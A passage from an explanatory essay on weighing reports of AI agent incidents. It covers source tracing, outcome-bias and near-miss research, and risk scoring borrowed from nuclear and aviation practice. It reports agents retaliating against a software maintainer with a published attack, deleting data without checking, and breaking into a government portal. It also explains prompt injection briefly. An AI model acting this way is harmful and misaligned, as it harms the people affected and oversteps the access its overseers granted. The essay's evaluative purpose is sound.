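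Others doubted that the agent had acted alone. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* concluded that no one could tell from the information online whether MJ Rathbun was an autonomous agent or a person pretending to be one. The Internet Governance Project asked whether the whole episode was a laboratory experiment, and whether Shambaugh was part of it.

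The agent's owner then came forward anonymously, called the project a social experiment and shared the file that defined the agent's personality. The file told the agent that it was a "scientific programming God" and should not "stand down" when it was right, but also that it should not be an asshole. It contained no instruction to attack anyone. The owner denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. Taken literally, one line of the owner's statement is an admission of telling the agent what to say, but in context the owner seems to have left out a "not". Someone retelling the story could make the line look like a confession by quoting it alone.

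Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that the agent wrote the attack without direction, 20% that the owner ordered or approved it, and 5% that a person was posing as an agent. The shared file makes the first possibility more plausible, but it comes from an anonymous person with a reason to play down their part. The agent could also edit the file, and the owner did not know when the line about standing down was added. The agent's account did not settle the question, since it claimed in one comment that it had deployed itself.

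Shambaugh argues that whether someone told the agent to retaliate matters little to victims, because harassment that is easy and untraceable is dangerous either way. But it matters a great deal for judging how agents tend to behave. Retaliation is evidence of that tendency when the agent wasn't told to do it, but harassment carried out on orders mainly shows what people can use agents for.

The case also shows why readers should check quotations and read both sides. Ars Technica, a technology news site, withdrew its article about the attack because it contained invented quotations from Shambaugh. Its *Editor's Note* (2026) attributes them to an AI tool. Searching Shambaugh's blog for the quoted words would have exposed them. Shambaugh estimated that a quarter of the online comments took the agent's side, generally where people had linked directly to the agent's post rather than to his account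 or the full discussion.

### A drone and a television season

Sometimes tracing a viral report shows that the event never happened. In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who led AI testing for the US Air Force, told a conference in London about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying missile sites. In his account, the drone killed its human operator when the operator withheld permission to strike. When its trainers penalised that, it destroyed the communications tower that the operator was using.

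The Royal Aeronautical Society, which hosted the conference, published a summary, and the story spread around the world within days. The Air Force denied running any such simulation. Hamilton then told the society that he "mis-spoke" and had been describing a thought experiment. The story is still an argument about how a badly chosen reward could go wrong, but it is not an observation of an AI system's behavior. Hamilton's job made him a credible first source, so readers needed to ask when the test took place and who had its results, as well as who told the story.

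In October 2026, several outlets reported that an AI agent had deleted a season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a Swedish reality show, weeks before its premiere. Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*, attributed the claim to reports, while Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) described AI's role as disputed. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* initially qualified the claim with "reportedly" but ended with the unqualified claim that the agent had "wiped the finished season".

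The broadcaster, TV4, has confirmed the damage. *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season* (Prada, 2026) reports that TV4 blamed human error and a failed backup. *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that TV4 denied a rogue AI agent had deleted the footage. The season needs a full re-edit, and the premiere has moved to 2027. TV4 has a reputation to protect, but its explanation is hardly flattering. Unless better evidence appears, the case should not count as an agent incident.

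### Ranking the evidence

It is better to rank claims than whole documents. Crane's post, for example, contains a command that Railway confirmed, a mistaken inference about backups and an agent's account of its own motives. From strongest to weakest, the kinds of evidence are:

1. Full logs from both ends. These are the agent's transcript, with its instructions and approval settings, and the records of the service it acted on. At PocketOS they would show how the agent came to use the token.
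2. Partial records that outsiders can inspect, such as MJ Rathbun's activity on GitHub. They may be accurate and still leave out the instruction that matters.
3. Facts on which opposing parties agree, and admissions that embarrass whoever makes them. Railway's admission that its API deleted volumes at once is one.
4. A party's dated account of what they saw or did. The word of a named person or company counts for more than that of an anonymous one, such as MJ Rathbun's owner.
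5. Dated reporting by a journalist who contacted the parties. It is seldom stronger than the statements behind it, but a journalist may obtain statements that nobody else has.
6. The agent's own explanation after the event. It can point to entries in the log, but it is poor evidence of motive.
7. A dated retelling that names its source. Its main value is that a reader can follow it back.
8. An undated retelling with no source. It shows that the story is circulating, and little else.

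## Judging the agent's decision apart from its outcome

The PocketOS data seemed lost on Saturday and was back on Sunday, but what the agent had done was the same. A reader who viewed its decision more favorably once the data was back was judging the decision by its outcome.

After tracing a report to the best available record, a reader has to judge how good the agent's decision was, given the information it had at the time. Psychologists have studied how well people make such judgments, and some have tested ways to help them. Most of their experiments concern doctors, gamblers and careless parents or drivers rather than machines.

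### Surgery, gambles and card decks

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, ran five experiments with students at the University of Pennsylvania. They gave participants everything the decision maker knew, including the odds, and then told them the result. Any effect of the result on participants' ratings of the decision was therefore outcome bias.

In the first experiment, 20 students rated the thinking behind 15 medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a heart condition had forced a 55-year-old man to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician went ahead. Students gave this decision an average of 0.85 if the operation succeeded and −0.05 if the man died. Across the matched cases, success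 added 0.70 points to the rating. Each student saw both endings at different places in the questionnaire, and many said they remembered their first answer and repeated it, which probably made the effect smaller.

The researchers asked eight of the students whether they should have taken the outcome into account. Seven said no, but their ratings showed the bias. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the outcome, but all four had rated successful decisions higher.

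A student might still suspect that the physician knew something the story left out. The third experiment dealt with this by using gambles on a fair roulette wheel. A man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated the choice to gamble at 7.5 when it paid off and −6.5 when it did not. Even the result of the option he turned down affected the ratings. Students rated taking the $200 at 15.1 when the gamble would have lost and 9.3 when it would have won.

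In the fifth experiment, the outcome changed whom people were willing to trust. The researchers asked 111 students to imagine that a classmate was choosing between two decks of cards for them both, and that they would each win $20 if the card drawn was red. One deck was half red, and nobody knew the mix in the other. In one version, the classmate drew from the unknown deck first and then switched to the half-red one. Switching made sense after a black card, which suggested that the unknown deck had fewer red cards, and made less sense after a red one.

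Yet when the classmate won both times, 13 students became more willing to let them choose again and one became less willing. When the classmate lost both times, three became more willing and 12 became less willing. The students put more trust in the worse decision maker. A company that gives an agent more permissions after a series of harmless jobs, without checking how the agent did them, could be making the same mistake.

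Attention may partly explain outcome bias, since a death on the operating table draws attention to the case against operating. In the second experiment, students gave more weight to the arguments for a physician's decision to operate if the operation had gone well. But this difference in weighting did not appear when the patient made the decision or when the decision was about a diagnostic test, even though outcome bias did.

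### A larger replication

Twenty students are too few to measure the size of an effect precisely. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated the heart surgery case with 692 people online. Each participant read only one ending, as readers of the news usually do. Before rating the decision, they had to answer questions about the story correctly, including one about the 8% death rate.

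The researchers reported the effect as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of the answers. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. When the physician had decided to operate, the average rating was 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a death, a *d* of 1.10. When the patient had decided, *d* was 0.77. No group read the story without an ending, so the study does not show how much success raised the ratings and how much failure lowered them.

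The replication also complicates the idea that people break their own rules when they judge decisions by outcome. Only 44 of 705 participants said that the outcome should not be taken into account, and they still rated successful decisions higher (*d* = 0.64), though an estimate from such a small group is rough. Most of the others thought that the outcome should count. They may have been defending the ratings they had just given, or they may really believe that a good decision is one that works out. If they believe that, they applied their own standard correctly, and the disagreement is over whether that standard is right.

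### Both endings side by side

Researchers can find out what people think on reflection by showing them both endings at once. Philosophers have long been interested in the answer because of a puzzle called moral luck. Two people drive home equally drunk. One hits and kills a child who stumbles in front of the car, and the other gets home safely. Many philosophers have assumed that people blame the first driver more, and have tried to reconcile this with the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control.

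Kneer and Machery, in *No luck for moral luck*, tested the assumption with a story about a mother who leaves her two-year-old son next to a full bath for five minutes while she answers the phone. In one ending he drowns, and in the other he is still standing where she left him. Each of 196 people read one ending. Those who read about the death thought the mother's action was more wrong (*d* = 0.44) and that she deserved more punishment (*d* = 0.79).

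Another 95 people read both endings and rated both mothers. The effects fell to 0.16 for wrongness and 0.47 for punishment. In this group, 89% rated the two actions equally wrong and 87% rated the mothers equally to blame, but only 64% gave them the same punishment. The small remaining effect for wrongness and blame therefore came from a minority.

These results suggest that most people who mark down an unlucky decision are making a mistake by their own standards. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a side-by-side comparison makes the purpose of the experiment fairly obvious, and some participants may have wanted to look consistent. But many people still tie punishment to the result after comparing the two cases, perhaps for practical reasons such as deterring others. After an agent's mishap, the quality of its decision should therefore be judged separately from what the company owes its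 customer. The architects, for example, may deserve more compensation if their surveys are lost than if they are restored.

### How the ending changes the perceived odds

In the surgery case, everyone knew the odds. Reports of agents' mishaps rarely give them, so readers have to guess how likely the harm was, and hindsight bias can affect their guess. Kneer and Skoczeń studied how this bias affects moral judgments in *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, which covers ten experiments with 2,043 participants.

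Their main story is about Ms Russel, a strawberry farmer whose workers live near a river that flooded two years ago. She has taken precautions against flooding in the past, but this year she expects no flood and spends the money on the workers' kitchens instead. In one ending the river stays low, and in the other an unexpected storm floods the houses, killing a worker and his two children.

Participants who read about the deaths thought that a flood had been more likely (*d* = 0.66) and that Ms Russel had had less reason to expect a dry year (0.78). They also judged her more negligent, meaning that she should have been aware of a substantial risk (0.61), and more to blame (0.70). The answers fitted a chain in which the bad ending made a flood seem more likely, which made her seem more negligent and therefore more blameworthy. Once the researchers accounted for perceived likelihood and negligence,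 the ending had no significant direct effect on blame, but about two-thirds of its effect on punishment was direct.

This kind of analysis relies on correlations between people's answers, so the judgments could come in a different order. Some psychologists argue that people first blame whoever caused the harm and then call them negligent to justify the blame. Kneer and Skoczeń's tests of three possible remedies help to decide between these accounts.

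For the first remedy, participants estimated the odds of a flood before they learned the ending, then answered all the questions again afterwards. Across two stories, this did not significantly reduce the ending's effect on judgments of negligence or blame, but it did reduce the effect on punishment.

The second remedy was to describe both possible endings and then say which one had happened. With this remedy, the ending no longer had a significant effect on the perceived odds or on judgments of negligence, and its effect on blame was about half as large as in a comparison group who read only one ending (0.48 versus 0.94).

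The third remedy also worked. Participants read that an expert witness had put the chance of a flood that year at 5%. The two groups then did not differ significantly in how likely they thought a flood had been or how negligent they thought Ms Russel was, and the effect on blame was much smaller. This supports the view that people's estimates of the odds affect how negligent they think she was, which in turn affects how much they blame her. If they called her negligent only to justify their blame, the expert's figure should have made little difference to how negligent she seemed. More than half of the participants still put the odds above 5%, so a more prominent figure might have worked even better.

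The table gives the size of the outcome effect in the flood story as Cohen's *d*. The last row comes from a separate experiment in which participants rated two farmers together, so its figures are only roughly comparable with the others.

| What participants did | Blame | Deserved punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Read one ending | 0.70 | 1.18 |
| Estimated the odds before learning the ending | 0.56 | 0.83 |
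| Read both possible endings, then learned which happened | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Read an expert's estimate of the odds | 0.38 | 0.63 |
| Judged both endings side by side | 0.49 | 0.63 |

The researchers repeated all the experiments with a story about a man who tests a repaired car by speeding through a usually deserted crossing, and the results were much the same. Estimating the odds first again did not reduce the effect on blame, which was 0.52 without the estimate and 0.68 with it.

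### Could it be reasonable updating?

Not everyone accepts the hindsight bias explanation. Nobes, Panagiotaki and Martin (2023), in *Moral luck and the roles of outcome and negligence in moral judgments*, used a story about a man, Garmess, who comes home early, knowing his family is away, and hears noises upstairs. He takes a gun, or in some versions a baseball bat, and kills the person he finds in his daughter's bedroom. The dead man is either a burglar or the daughter's boyfriend, who had come with her keys to collect some of her things.

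The 300 participants judged Garmess more negligent when the victim was the boyfriend. Nobes and colleagues argue that this may be sensible, because the two groups had different information. People who read about the burglar had no reason to imagine an innocent visitor, while those who read about the boyfriend learned that there could be one and could reasonably conclude that Garmess should have called out before he attacked.

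In a second experiment, with 241 participants, the ending made no significant difference to judgments of negligence, blame or punishment when Garmess was unarmed. So people do not automatically condemn whoever is involved in a bad result. Nobes and colleagues cite an earlier meta-analysis by Robbennolt that found an average correlation of only 0.17 between the severity of an outcome and blame. This is equivalent to a *d* of roughly 0.35, well below the effects in the surgery and flood stories.

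Reasonable updating is a good explanation when the ending reveals a possibility readers had not considered. It does not explain the surgery ratings, because everyone who rated the physician already knew that 8% of patients die. It is also a weak explanation for the roulette case, where the possible outcomes were already known.

Readers often learn about new risks from reports about agents. Before the PocketOS deletion, few would have known that one command could affect a volume and its backups together. Judging the agent fairly depends on whether it could have known this too, and it could have learned it from Railway's documentation. If it did not look, that is a legitimate reason to mark it down, and it would be just as good a reason if the command had failed.

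### Blaming machines

People might judge a machine's decisions differently from a person's. In *Blaming Humans and Machines*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023) studied blame for harm caused by AI in three experiments with 1,153 participants. In the second, 406 people read about a hospital that uses an AI system to assess emergency patients. A woman arrives after three days of nausea and discomfort in her left arm, both common symptoms of a heart attack, and the system classes her as non-critical. After an eight-hour wait, either a doctor examines her and prescribes medication, or she has a heart attack and dies.

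Participants blamed the system, its developer and the hospital more when the woman died, and the increase was largest for the hospital. After allowing for the other factors in the experiment, whether she died explained about 7% of the variation in blame for the hospital, compared with 2% each for the system and its developer. Blame for the developer depended more on whether the system had given a discriminatory reason for its decision, such as the patient being a woman.

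Across all three experiments, harm and unfairness had little or no effect on how much people blamed the system itself. Their blame depended more on whether they thought a machine was the kind of thing one can blame. In the hospital experiment, participants who mentioned the developer or the hospital when explaining their answer blamed the system less.

Other results conflict. In an experiment by Stuart and Kneer, described in *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025), 513 participants were less willing to blame an AI after a bad outcome than after a neutral one. Stuart and Kneer's explanation is that a bad outcome makes people look for a human who can answer for it. But in a study by Hong, described in the same paper, 248 people read about car accidents and blamed a self-driving car more than a human driver. They also assigned more blame when the accident was more severe.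 The direction of the effect may depend on the kind of machine, or on whether the story includes an obvious human to blame.

Manoli and colleagues' own experiments concern a different error, in which people judge every AI by the conduct of one. Participants read about an office assistant, either a chatbot or a person. In one version, the assistant deliberately installs malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind, and this disrupts everyone's work. In the other, the assistant installs ordinary software by the standard procedure.

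In the first experiment, with 720 participants, the sabotage lowered people's opinion of the assistant and of others of its kind, whether the assistant was a chatbot or a person. In the second, with 684 participants, the researchers gave the assistant a name and asked about AIs or humans in general. The sabotage still lowered opinions of AIs in general but not of humans in general.

It is reasonable to generalise somewhat from one copy of a model to another, but a flaw in one company's coding agent is much weaker evidence that another company's email assistant has the same flaw.

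Blame is also a poor measure of danger. A rotten branch may be very dangerous to walk under, but nobody blames it for falling. In the hospital experiment, the researchers varied the ending independently of everything else, which is the right design, but they asked about blame. Manoli and colleagues came closer to asking about danger by having participants rate, for example, how likely the assistant was to do something illegal against orders. However, the assistant in the bad version meant to do harm, so the two versions differed in intent as well as outcome.

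Neither study therefore shows how much a bad ending alone makes an agent seem more dangerous. A direct test could use the architects' shared drive. Two groups would read the same transcript, in which the agent deletes the folder without opening it, but only one group would learn that the snapshots had stopped. Both would then estimate in how many of its next hundred clean-up jobs the agent would delete something without checking it first. The experiments on people suggest that the groups' estimates would probably differ, but not by how much.

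### When the outcome is evidence

The main objection to ignoring outcomes is that they can be evidence of whether a decision was good. Baron and Hershey accept this. Someone who knows only that a decision ended badly can reasonably suspect that it was a bad decision. Their experiments removed this reason for suspicion by telling participants everything the decision maker knew, but someone who reads a headline about an agent doesn't have that information.

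Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that an agent is careless, meaning it tends to delete files without checking them. Suppose also that 20% of a careless agent's clean-up jobs end in harm, compared with 5% of a careful agent's. The reader then hears only that one of the agent's clean-up jobs ended in harm.

Out of 1,000 agents like this one, 300 would be careless, and 60 of those would cause harm on a given job. The other 700 would be careful, and 35 of those would cause harm. So 60 of the 95 harmful jobs would be the work of careless agents:

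P(careless | harm) = (0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.05) = 0.06 / 0.095 ≈ 0.63

The news of the harm has raised the reader's estimate that the agent is careless from 30% to about 63%. The strength of this evidence depends on the likelihood ratio, which is 4 here because the probability of harm is 0.2 with a careless agent and 0.05 with a careful one. A harmless ending would be much weaker evidence in the other direction, lowering the estimate only to about 27%, because most jobs end harmlessly whether the agent is careless or careful.

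Now suppose that the reader also gets the full transcript. It shows that the agent deleted the folder without opening it or looking for a copy. That alone might make the reader 95% sure that the agent is careless, with a 5% chance that a normally careful agent had made a rare slip. Whether the files were then lost depended on the backups, not on the agent's habits. If there was a 20% chance that the snapshots had stopped, the chance was 20% for a careless agent and 20% for a careful one that had slipped. The likelihood ratio is 0.2 / 0.2, or 1, and the ending changes nothing:

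P(careless | transcript and harm) = (0.95 × 0.2) / (0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.2) = 0.95

A reader who marks the agent down for carelessness in the transcript and again for the lost files is counting the same evidence twice.

The outcome adds no evidence about the agent's decision only when the transcript is complete and nothing but chance separates the action from the result. Either condition can fail. In the PocketOS case, outsiders have only the command and the agent's later reply, so they can still learn something from the result about what the agent did beforehand. If an agent rewrites a payment system and the system crashes the next day, the crash may reveal a bug that was in the transcript but that the reader lacked the skill to notice. The crash is then evidence about the quality of the work, and the reader should find the bug and ask whether a competent engineer would have caught it with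 the information available at the time.

A reader can also learn about the odds from an outcome. Baron and Hershey compare this to drawing from a deck of unknown cards, where each draw gives some evidence of what the deck contains. If the architects had no idea how often their snapshots failed, losing the surveys gave them a reason to raise their estimate, though that estimate concerns the backups and not the agent.

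### Grading before the ending, or with both

The safest way to avoid outcome bias is to grade the decision before learning how it ended. This takes two people. One cuts the transcript off at the agent's last action before the result became known, and removes anything that gives the ending away, such as the user's angry reply, the agent's apology or the title of the news story. The other reads what remains and grades the decision.

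The grader may still guess from the review itself that something went wrong, because, as Baron and Hershey point out, people seldom set up inquiries into decisions that turned out well. An organisation that reviews its own agents can reduce this problem by mixing in transcripts of similar jobs that ended harmlessly. This also catches careless decisions that nobody would otherwise have looked at, including those behind near misses.

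A grader could use Baron and Hershey's scale, which runs from −3 to 3. The grader should also write down what the agent could have checked, how hard the check would have been, and how likely each possible result was at the time. On the architects' drive, the agent could have opened the folder or looked for a snapshot in a few seconds. It also used a command that bypassed the recycle bin. A grader might reasonably give that decision −2, "incorrect, all things considered". If the agent had confirmed the previous night's snapshot first, the same grader might give the decision 1.

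This grade has to be final, because a preliminary opinion is not enough protection against outcome bias. In Kneer and Skoczeń's experiments, people who estimated the odds before learning the outcome were still influenced by it when they judged the case afterwards. Once the grader knows the outcome, they should change the grade only if they can name something it revealed about what the agent knew or could have found out. For example, they could change it because the documentation contained a warning and the agent never opened it, but not just because eleven surveys are gone.

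Most people who judge a viral incident already know how it ended, but they can still write a second version in which the same actions led to the opposite result, and grade the two together. For PocketOS, one version would stop on the Saturday, with the data apparently lost, and the other on the Sunday, with the data restored. The grades should be the same unless the grader can point to a difference in the information available to the agent. The evidence for this method is fairly good. Comparing two endings reduced the effect of the outcome in experiments by Kneer and Machery and by Kneer and Skoczeń, though it did not eliminate it. None of the participants were grading AI agents, so an organisation that adopts the method should check that it works on its own cases. A language model used as a grader may need the same precautions.

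It also helps to ask someone with no stake in the case to estimate the odds. For a deletion, this could be a storage engineer's estimate of how often a company of that size has no usable backup. The expert's figure worked in the flood story even though many participants did not fully accept it. The grader should ask for the estimate without saying how the incident ended, because experts can have hindsight bias too. The grader should then keep the figure next to the question while answering.

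## Scoring near misses by what could have happened

Potential severity needs its own score, because a grade for an agent's decision does not measure how much harm the decision could have done. This score matters most for near misses, where little or no harm occurred. People tend to misjudge near misses, usually by finding them too reassuring.

### Why near misses reassure people

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. Chance had helped to prevent failure in the near miss, but participants rated that manager about as highly as the successful one. They rated the manager who failed significantly differently.

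In a second set of experiments, people with information about near misses chose a riskier option than people without it. Dillon and Tinsley show in a supplement that, in one of these experiments, both groups saw the same screen of failure data, except that only the near-miss group received the last paragraph.

Dillon and Tinsley concluded that near misses made these participants feel safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the odds of failure. They preferred this explanation to the possibility that near misses had given participants real evidence that failure was unlikely. They suggest that people feel risk through association but calculate it by applying rules. If they are right, a manager could put the chance of losing a database at 15% and still feel relaxed because the last deletion turned out fine. An organisation can guard against this by deciding in advance what it will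 do at a given probability.

How people describe a near miss to themselves also affects how much risk they take later. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) studied decisions about hazards such as cruises in hurricane season and deep-water oil drilling. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not happen underestimated the danger the next time and took more risk. Seeing it as a disaster that almost happened countered this effect.

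The risk communication consultant Sandman (2014) describes the same research using the terms "resilient" near misses, where good work seems to have prevented the accident, and "vulnerable" ones, where luck seems to have. Hearing about a resilient near miss made people much less likely to take precautions. People who heard about a vulnerable one took precautions about as often as people who heard of no near miss. So an alarming description of a near miss mostly removes the false comfort and adds little extra caution.

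The recovery of the architects' folder can be described in two ways. "The nightly snapshot saved the surveys" makes the practice sound well protected, while "The surveys survived because the provider had switched on snapshots that nobody at the practice knew about" makes it sound lucky. If the second sentence is true, so is the first, but a report that contains only the first will reassure people more than it should.

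Near misses do not always make people complacent. In *Close encounters*, Dillon cites a study of two hurricanes that threatened the Carolinas in 1996. The first missed South Carolina, but the researchers found no evidence of a "cry wolf" effect, in which people take the next warning less seriously.

### When comfort is reasonable

Sandman also explains why safety professionals and other people draw opposite lessons from the same event. Safety professionals believe they know roughly how many near misses a dangerous habit produces for each accident, so they take more near misses as a sign that more accidents are likely. Most people do not know this ratio, so they see every near miss without an accident as a reason to think accidents are rare. Sandman accepts that this inference can be rational.

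A single near miss is weak evidence of safety. Suppose an office manager thinks it equally likely that 2% or 20% of unchecked deletions end in permanent loss. The chance that a deletion ends harmlessly is 98% if the lower figure is right and 80% if the higher one is. After one harmless deletion, the manager should raise the probability that the lower figure is right from 50% to only about 55%. After ten in a row, that probability should be about 88%.

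The same ten deletions are also bad news, because they show that the agent keeps deleting things without checking and that no permission limit or confirmation prompt stops it. In the architects' calculation of yearly risk, they should raise the first two probabilities and lower the third. Someone who notices only that the files were recovered misses the evidence for raising the first two.

Accidents can mislead people in the other direction. Sandman points out that after a tank explodes, investigators nearly always find earlier near misses. Those near misses were useful warnings only if the tanks that did not explode had fewer of them.

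Organisations can prompt people to examine near misses more critically. *Using organizational messages to improve the recognition of near-miss events on projects* (Dillon, Tinsley and Rogers, 2014) reports three studies in which subtle messages stressing accountability, the importance of the project or aversion to risk had this effect on both MBA students and NASA managers and contractors. However, people who examine an event more critically may not take fewer risks afterwards.

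### Getting used to risk

When an organisation has many near misses and no disaster, its standards can slip. The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the term "normalization of deviance" for when people in an organisation get so used to breaking their own safety rules that they stop noticing. Schneier (2016), in *IT Security and the Normalization of Deviance*, quotes an account in which outsiders still see the behaviour as deviant. The best-known case is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after a rubber seal called an O-ring failed. NASA had kept flying even though earlier flights had come back with damaged O-rings.

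The security researcher Johann Rehberger argues that companies are treating AI agents in the same way, in an essay that Willison (2025) quotes at length in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. Rehberger's main concern is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions for the agent in text it will read, such as a web page. Agents do not reliably follow their users' instructions, especially when an attacker is involved, yet companies let them take actions with serious consequences. Most of the time nothing goes wrong, so companies relax their controls or stop having people check the agents' work because "it worked last time".

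This is an argument from analogy, and Rehberger does not count how many companies have relaxed their controls for this reason. Some may have done so because newer models make fewer mistakes, which would be sensible if they had measured the improvement. The argument is most persuasive for deliberate attacks, because a year without a successful prompt injection is evidence of good security only if people tried to attack the agent that year.

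A company could check whether this is happening by keeping a dated list of the controls on its agents, with the reason for each change. "We removed the approval step after the agent passed 500 test cases that included attacks" is a reason. "We removed the approval step because nobody ever rejected anything" might also be one, but it could equally mean that the people approving the actions had stopped reading them.

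### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a public website with statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based partly on documents that a minister tabled in parliament. The internal agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models and was researching medical spending. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it hacked into the Medicare portal and retrieved public and non-public data.

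OpenAI later told Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, that the agent had found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent without a password through the public interface. The agent had read parts of internal program files, listed other files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records, personal information or credentials, deleted anything, or kept its access. OpenAI had an interest in that conclusion, but Prime Minister Anthony Albanese also said in September that investigators did not believe the agent had accessed personal information, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). He described the portal's contents as non-sensitive.

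The breach was therefore small when judged by its harm. In November, Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) quoted Albanese as calling its direct implications "minor" and the incident "completely unacceptable". He said a similar incident in other areas might have more serious implications. The government announced plans for an AI safety regulator the same day. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach of a government portal* (2026) reports that the new standards would require companies to notify the government of such incidents quickly.

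Albanese was right to look beyond the actual harm, although a politician's verdict is not a severity score. Anyone who can make a server run instructions and save a file on it may also be able to alter or delete what it holds, so false or missing spending statistics were a credible outcome. A leak of patient records is a separate scenario because it would also have required a route from the portal to the systems that hold those records. Investigators can establish whether such a route existed, and readers who don't know should not assume either answer.

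Detection also failed. Services Australia began investigating only after it read an email from OpenAI on 11 September, twelve weeks after the breach. A malicious intruder could have had all that time to do damage.

At the November press conference, the defence minister, Richard Marles, said a review had found Australia's existing cybersecurity protections to be "really good". Albanese had described a vulnerable near miss, while Marles described a resilient one. Both may have had good grounds, but research by Tinsley and colleagues suggests that Marles's description would make people relax more.

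### Accident precursors at nuclear plants

Industries with long experience of near misses score them in ways that do not depend on how alarming the story sounds. Since the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has had a programme for finding "precursors", events that could have led to reactor core damage. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) describes the programme.

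1. Plant operators send the NRC reports of certain events. A national laboratory compares the reports with a list of criteria, such as a loss of outside power or the failure of a safety system, and screens out about 85% of them.
2. An analyst reviews the rest. Simple, deliberately pessimistic assumptions are often enough to show that an event was not a precursor.
3. For those that remain, the analyst adjusts a risk model of that particular plant to match what happened, and calculates the chance of core damage.
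4. The analyst considers what the crew could have done to recover, and records the main uncertainties.
5. A second analyst and a manager check the work. If the event is a precursor, the plant's operator gets 30 days to comment.

The calculation takes one of two forms. If something happened that could start an accident, such as a loss of outside power, the analyst treats that event as certain and calculates the conditional core damage probability:

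P(core damage | what happened)

In the model, the analyst counts equipment that failed as failed, but gives equipment that worked its ordinary chance of failing rather than assuming it was bound to work because it did.

The other form is for a plant whose safety equipment was out of order while nothing else went wrong. The analyst compares the probability of core damage over that period with what it would have been if the equipment had worked. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* gives the same thresholds for both forms. An event generally counts as a precursor at one in a million, an important precursor at one in 10,000, and a significant precursor at one in 1,000.

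In 1996, a transformer fault during a storm cut off the Catawba 2 reactor from the grid, and one of its emergency generators could not supply power to its part of the plant. Operators fixed this after 2 hours and 25 minutes, and the core was unharmed. The NRC puts the chance of core damage at 2 × 10⁻³, or one in 500. At Davis-Besse in 2002, the problems included damage to the reactor vessel's lid and a possible blockage in the emergency cooling system. No accident had begun, but the NRC puts the chance of core damage at 6 × 10⁻³, about one in 170. Several of the 2024 precursors listed by the NRC were less dramatic faults in emergency diesel generators, which a plant needs only if its normal power supply fails.

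The architects could use the second form of the calculation for the expired payment card. By their figures, the yearly risk of permanently losing important files is 0.25% with the snapshots and 5% with no backups. If the snapshots were off for three months, the added risk was (5% − 0.25%) × 3/12, or about 1.2 percentage points. This figure measures the harm the lapsed card could have caused, whether or not the agent tidied the drive during those months.

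NRC analysts also look for faults that overlap in time. For example, one emergency generator might have been broken for a month, and the other out for maintenance for five days of that month. The plant was at much greater risk on those five days. A company investigating an agent's mishap could similarly look for days when the agent had permission to delete files and the backups were not working.

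Nuclear regulators have detailed models of each plant, built up over decades. Most companies that use agents have nothing comparable, so they can copy the regulators' reasoning more easily than they can match its precision.

### Event risk classification in aviation

Airlines use a quicker method that needs no computer model. ICAO's *Aviation Risk Management Solutions (ARMS) and Event Risk Classification (ERC)* (2024), guidance from the United Nations agency for civil aviation, describes a method that asks two questions about an event:

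1. If the event had escalated into an accident, what would have been the most credible outcome?
2. How effective were the barriers that remained between the event and that outcome?

Suppose a maintenance error weakens an airliner's brakes, and the plane bursts a few tyres on landing. The actual harm is the burst tyres. In the worst conceivable accident, the plane runs off the runway and everyone on board dies. But most low-speed overruns do not kill everyone, so the most credible outcome might be a few injuries. The assessor scores that outcome, then asks what else could have stopped the plane, such as reverse thrust or the unused length of runway.

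The answers determine the event's box in a grid with four levels of severity and four levels of barrier effectiveness. Each box has a value, from 1 for a harmless event to 2,500 for the most serious. The values rise steeply, so that one very close call outweighs many trivial ones. They fall into green, yellow and red bands, which help an airline decide what to investigate first.

Assessors using this method do not estimate how likely the event was, since it has already happened. This removes one source of guesswork, but judging the barriers is still partly subjective. ICAO's *Event Risk Assessment Methodologies* adds that the sum of an airline's event scores indicates how much risk it took in the past. The total would also rise if staff simply reported more events, so it is easier to interpret when reporting is steady.

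For the architects' folder, the most credible bad outcome was losing the surveys and having to measure eleven buildings again. Once the agent had run its command, only the nightly snapshot could prevent that, so the score depends on how reliable the practice's snapshots were.

ICAO acknowledges the method's limits. The working group that developed it no longer meets, nobody has reviewed it since 2010, and its designers intended it only for aviation. It also assumes that accidents develop along a single chain of events. An organisation that adapted it for agents would first have to list its own barriers, such as permission limits, approval steps, monitoring and backups.

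### METR's scales for overreach and deception

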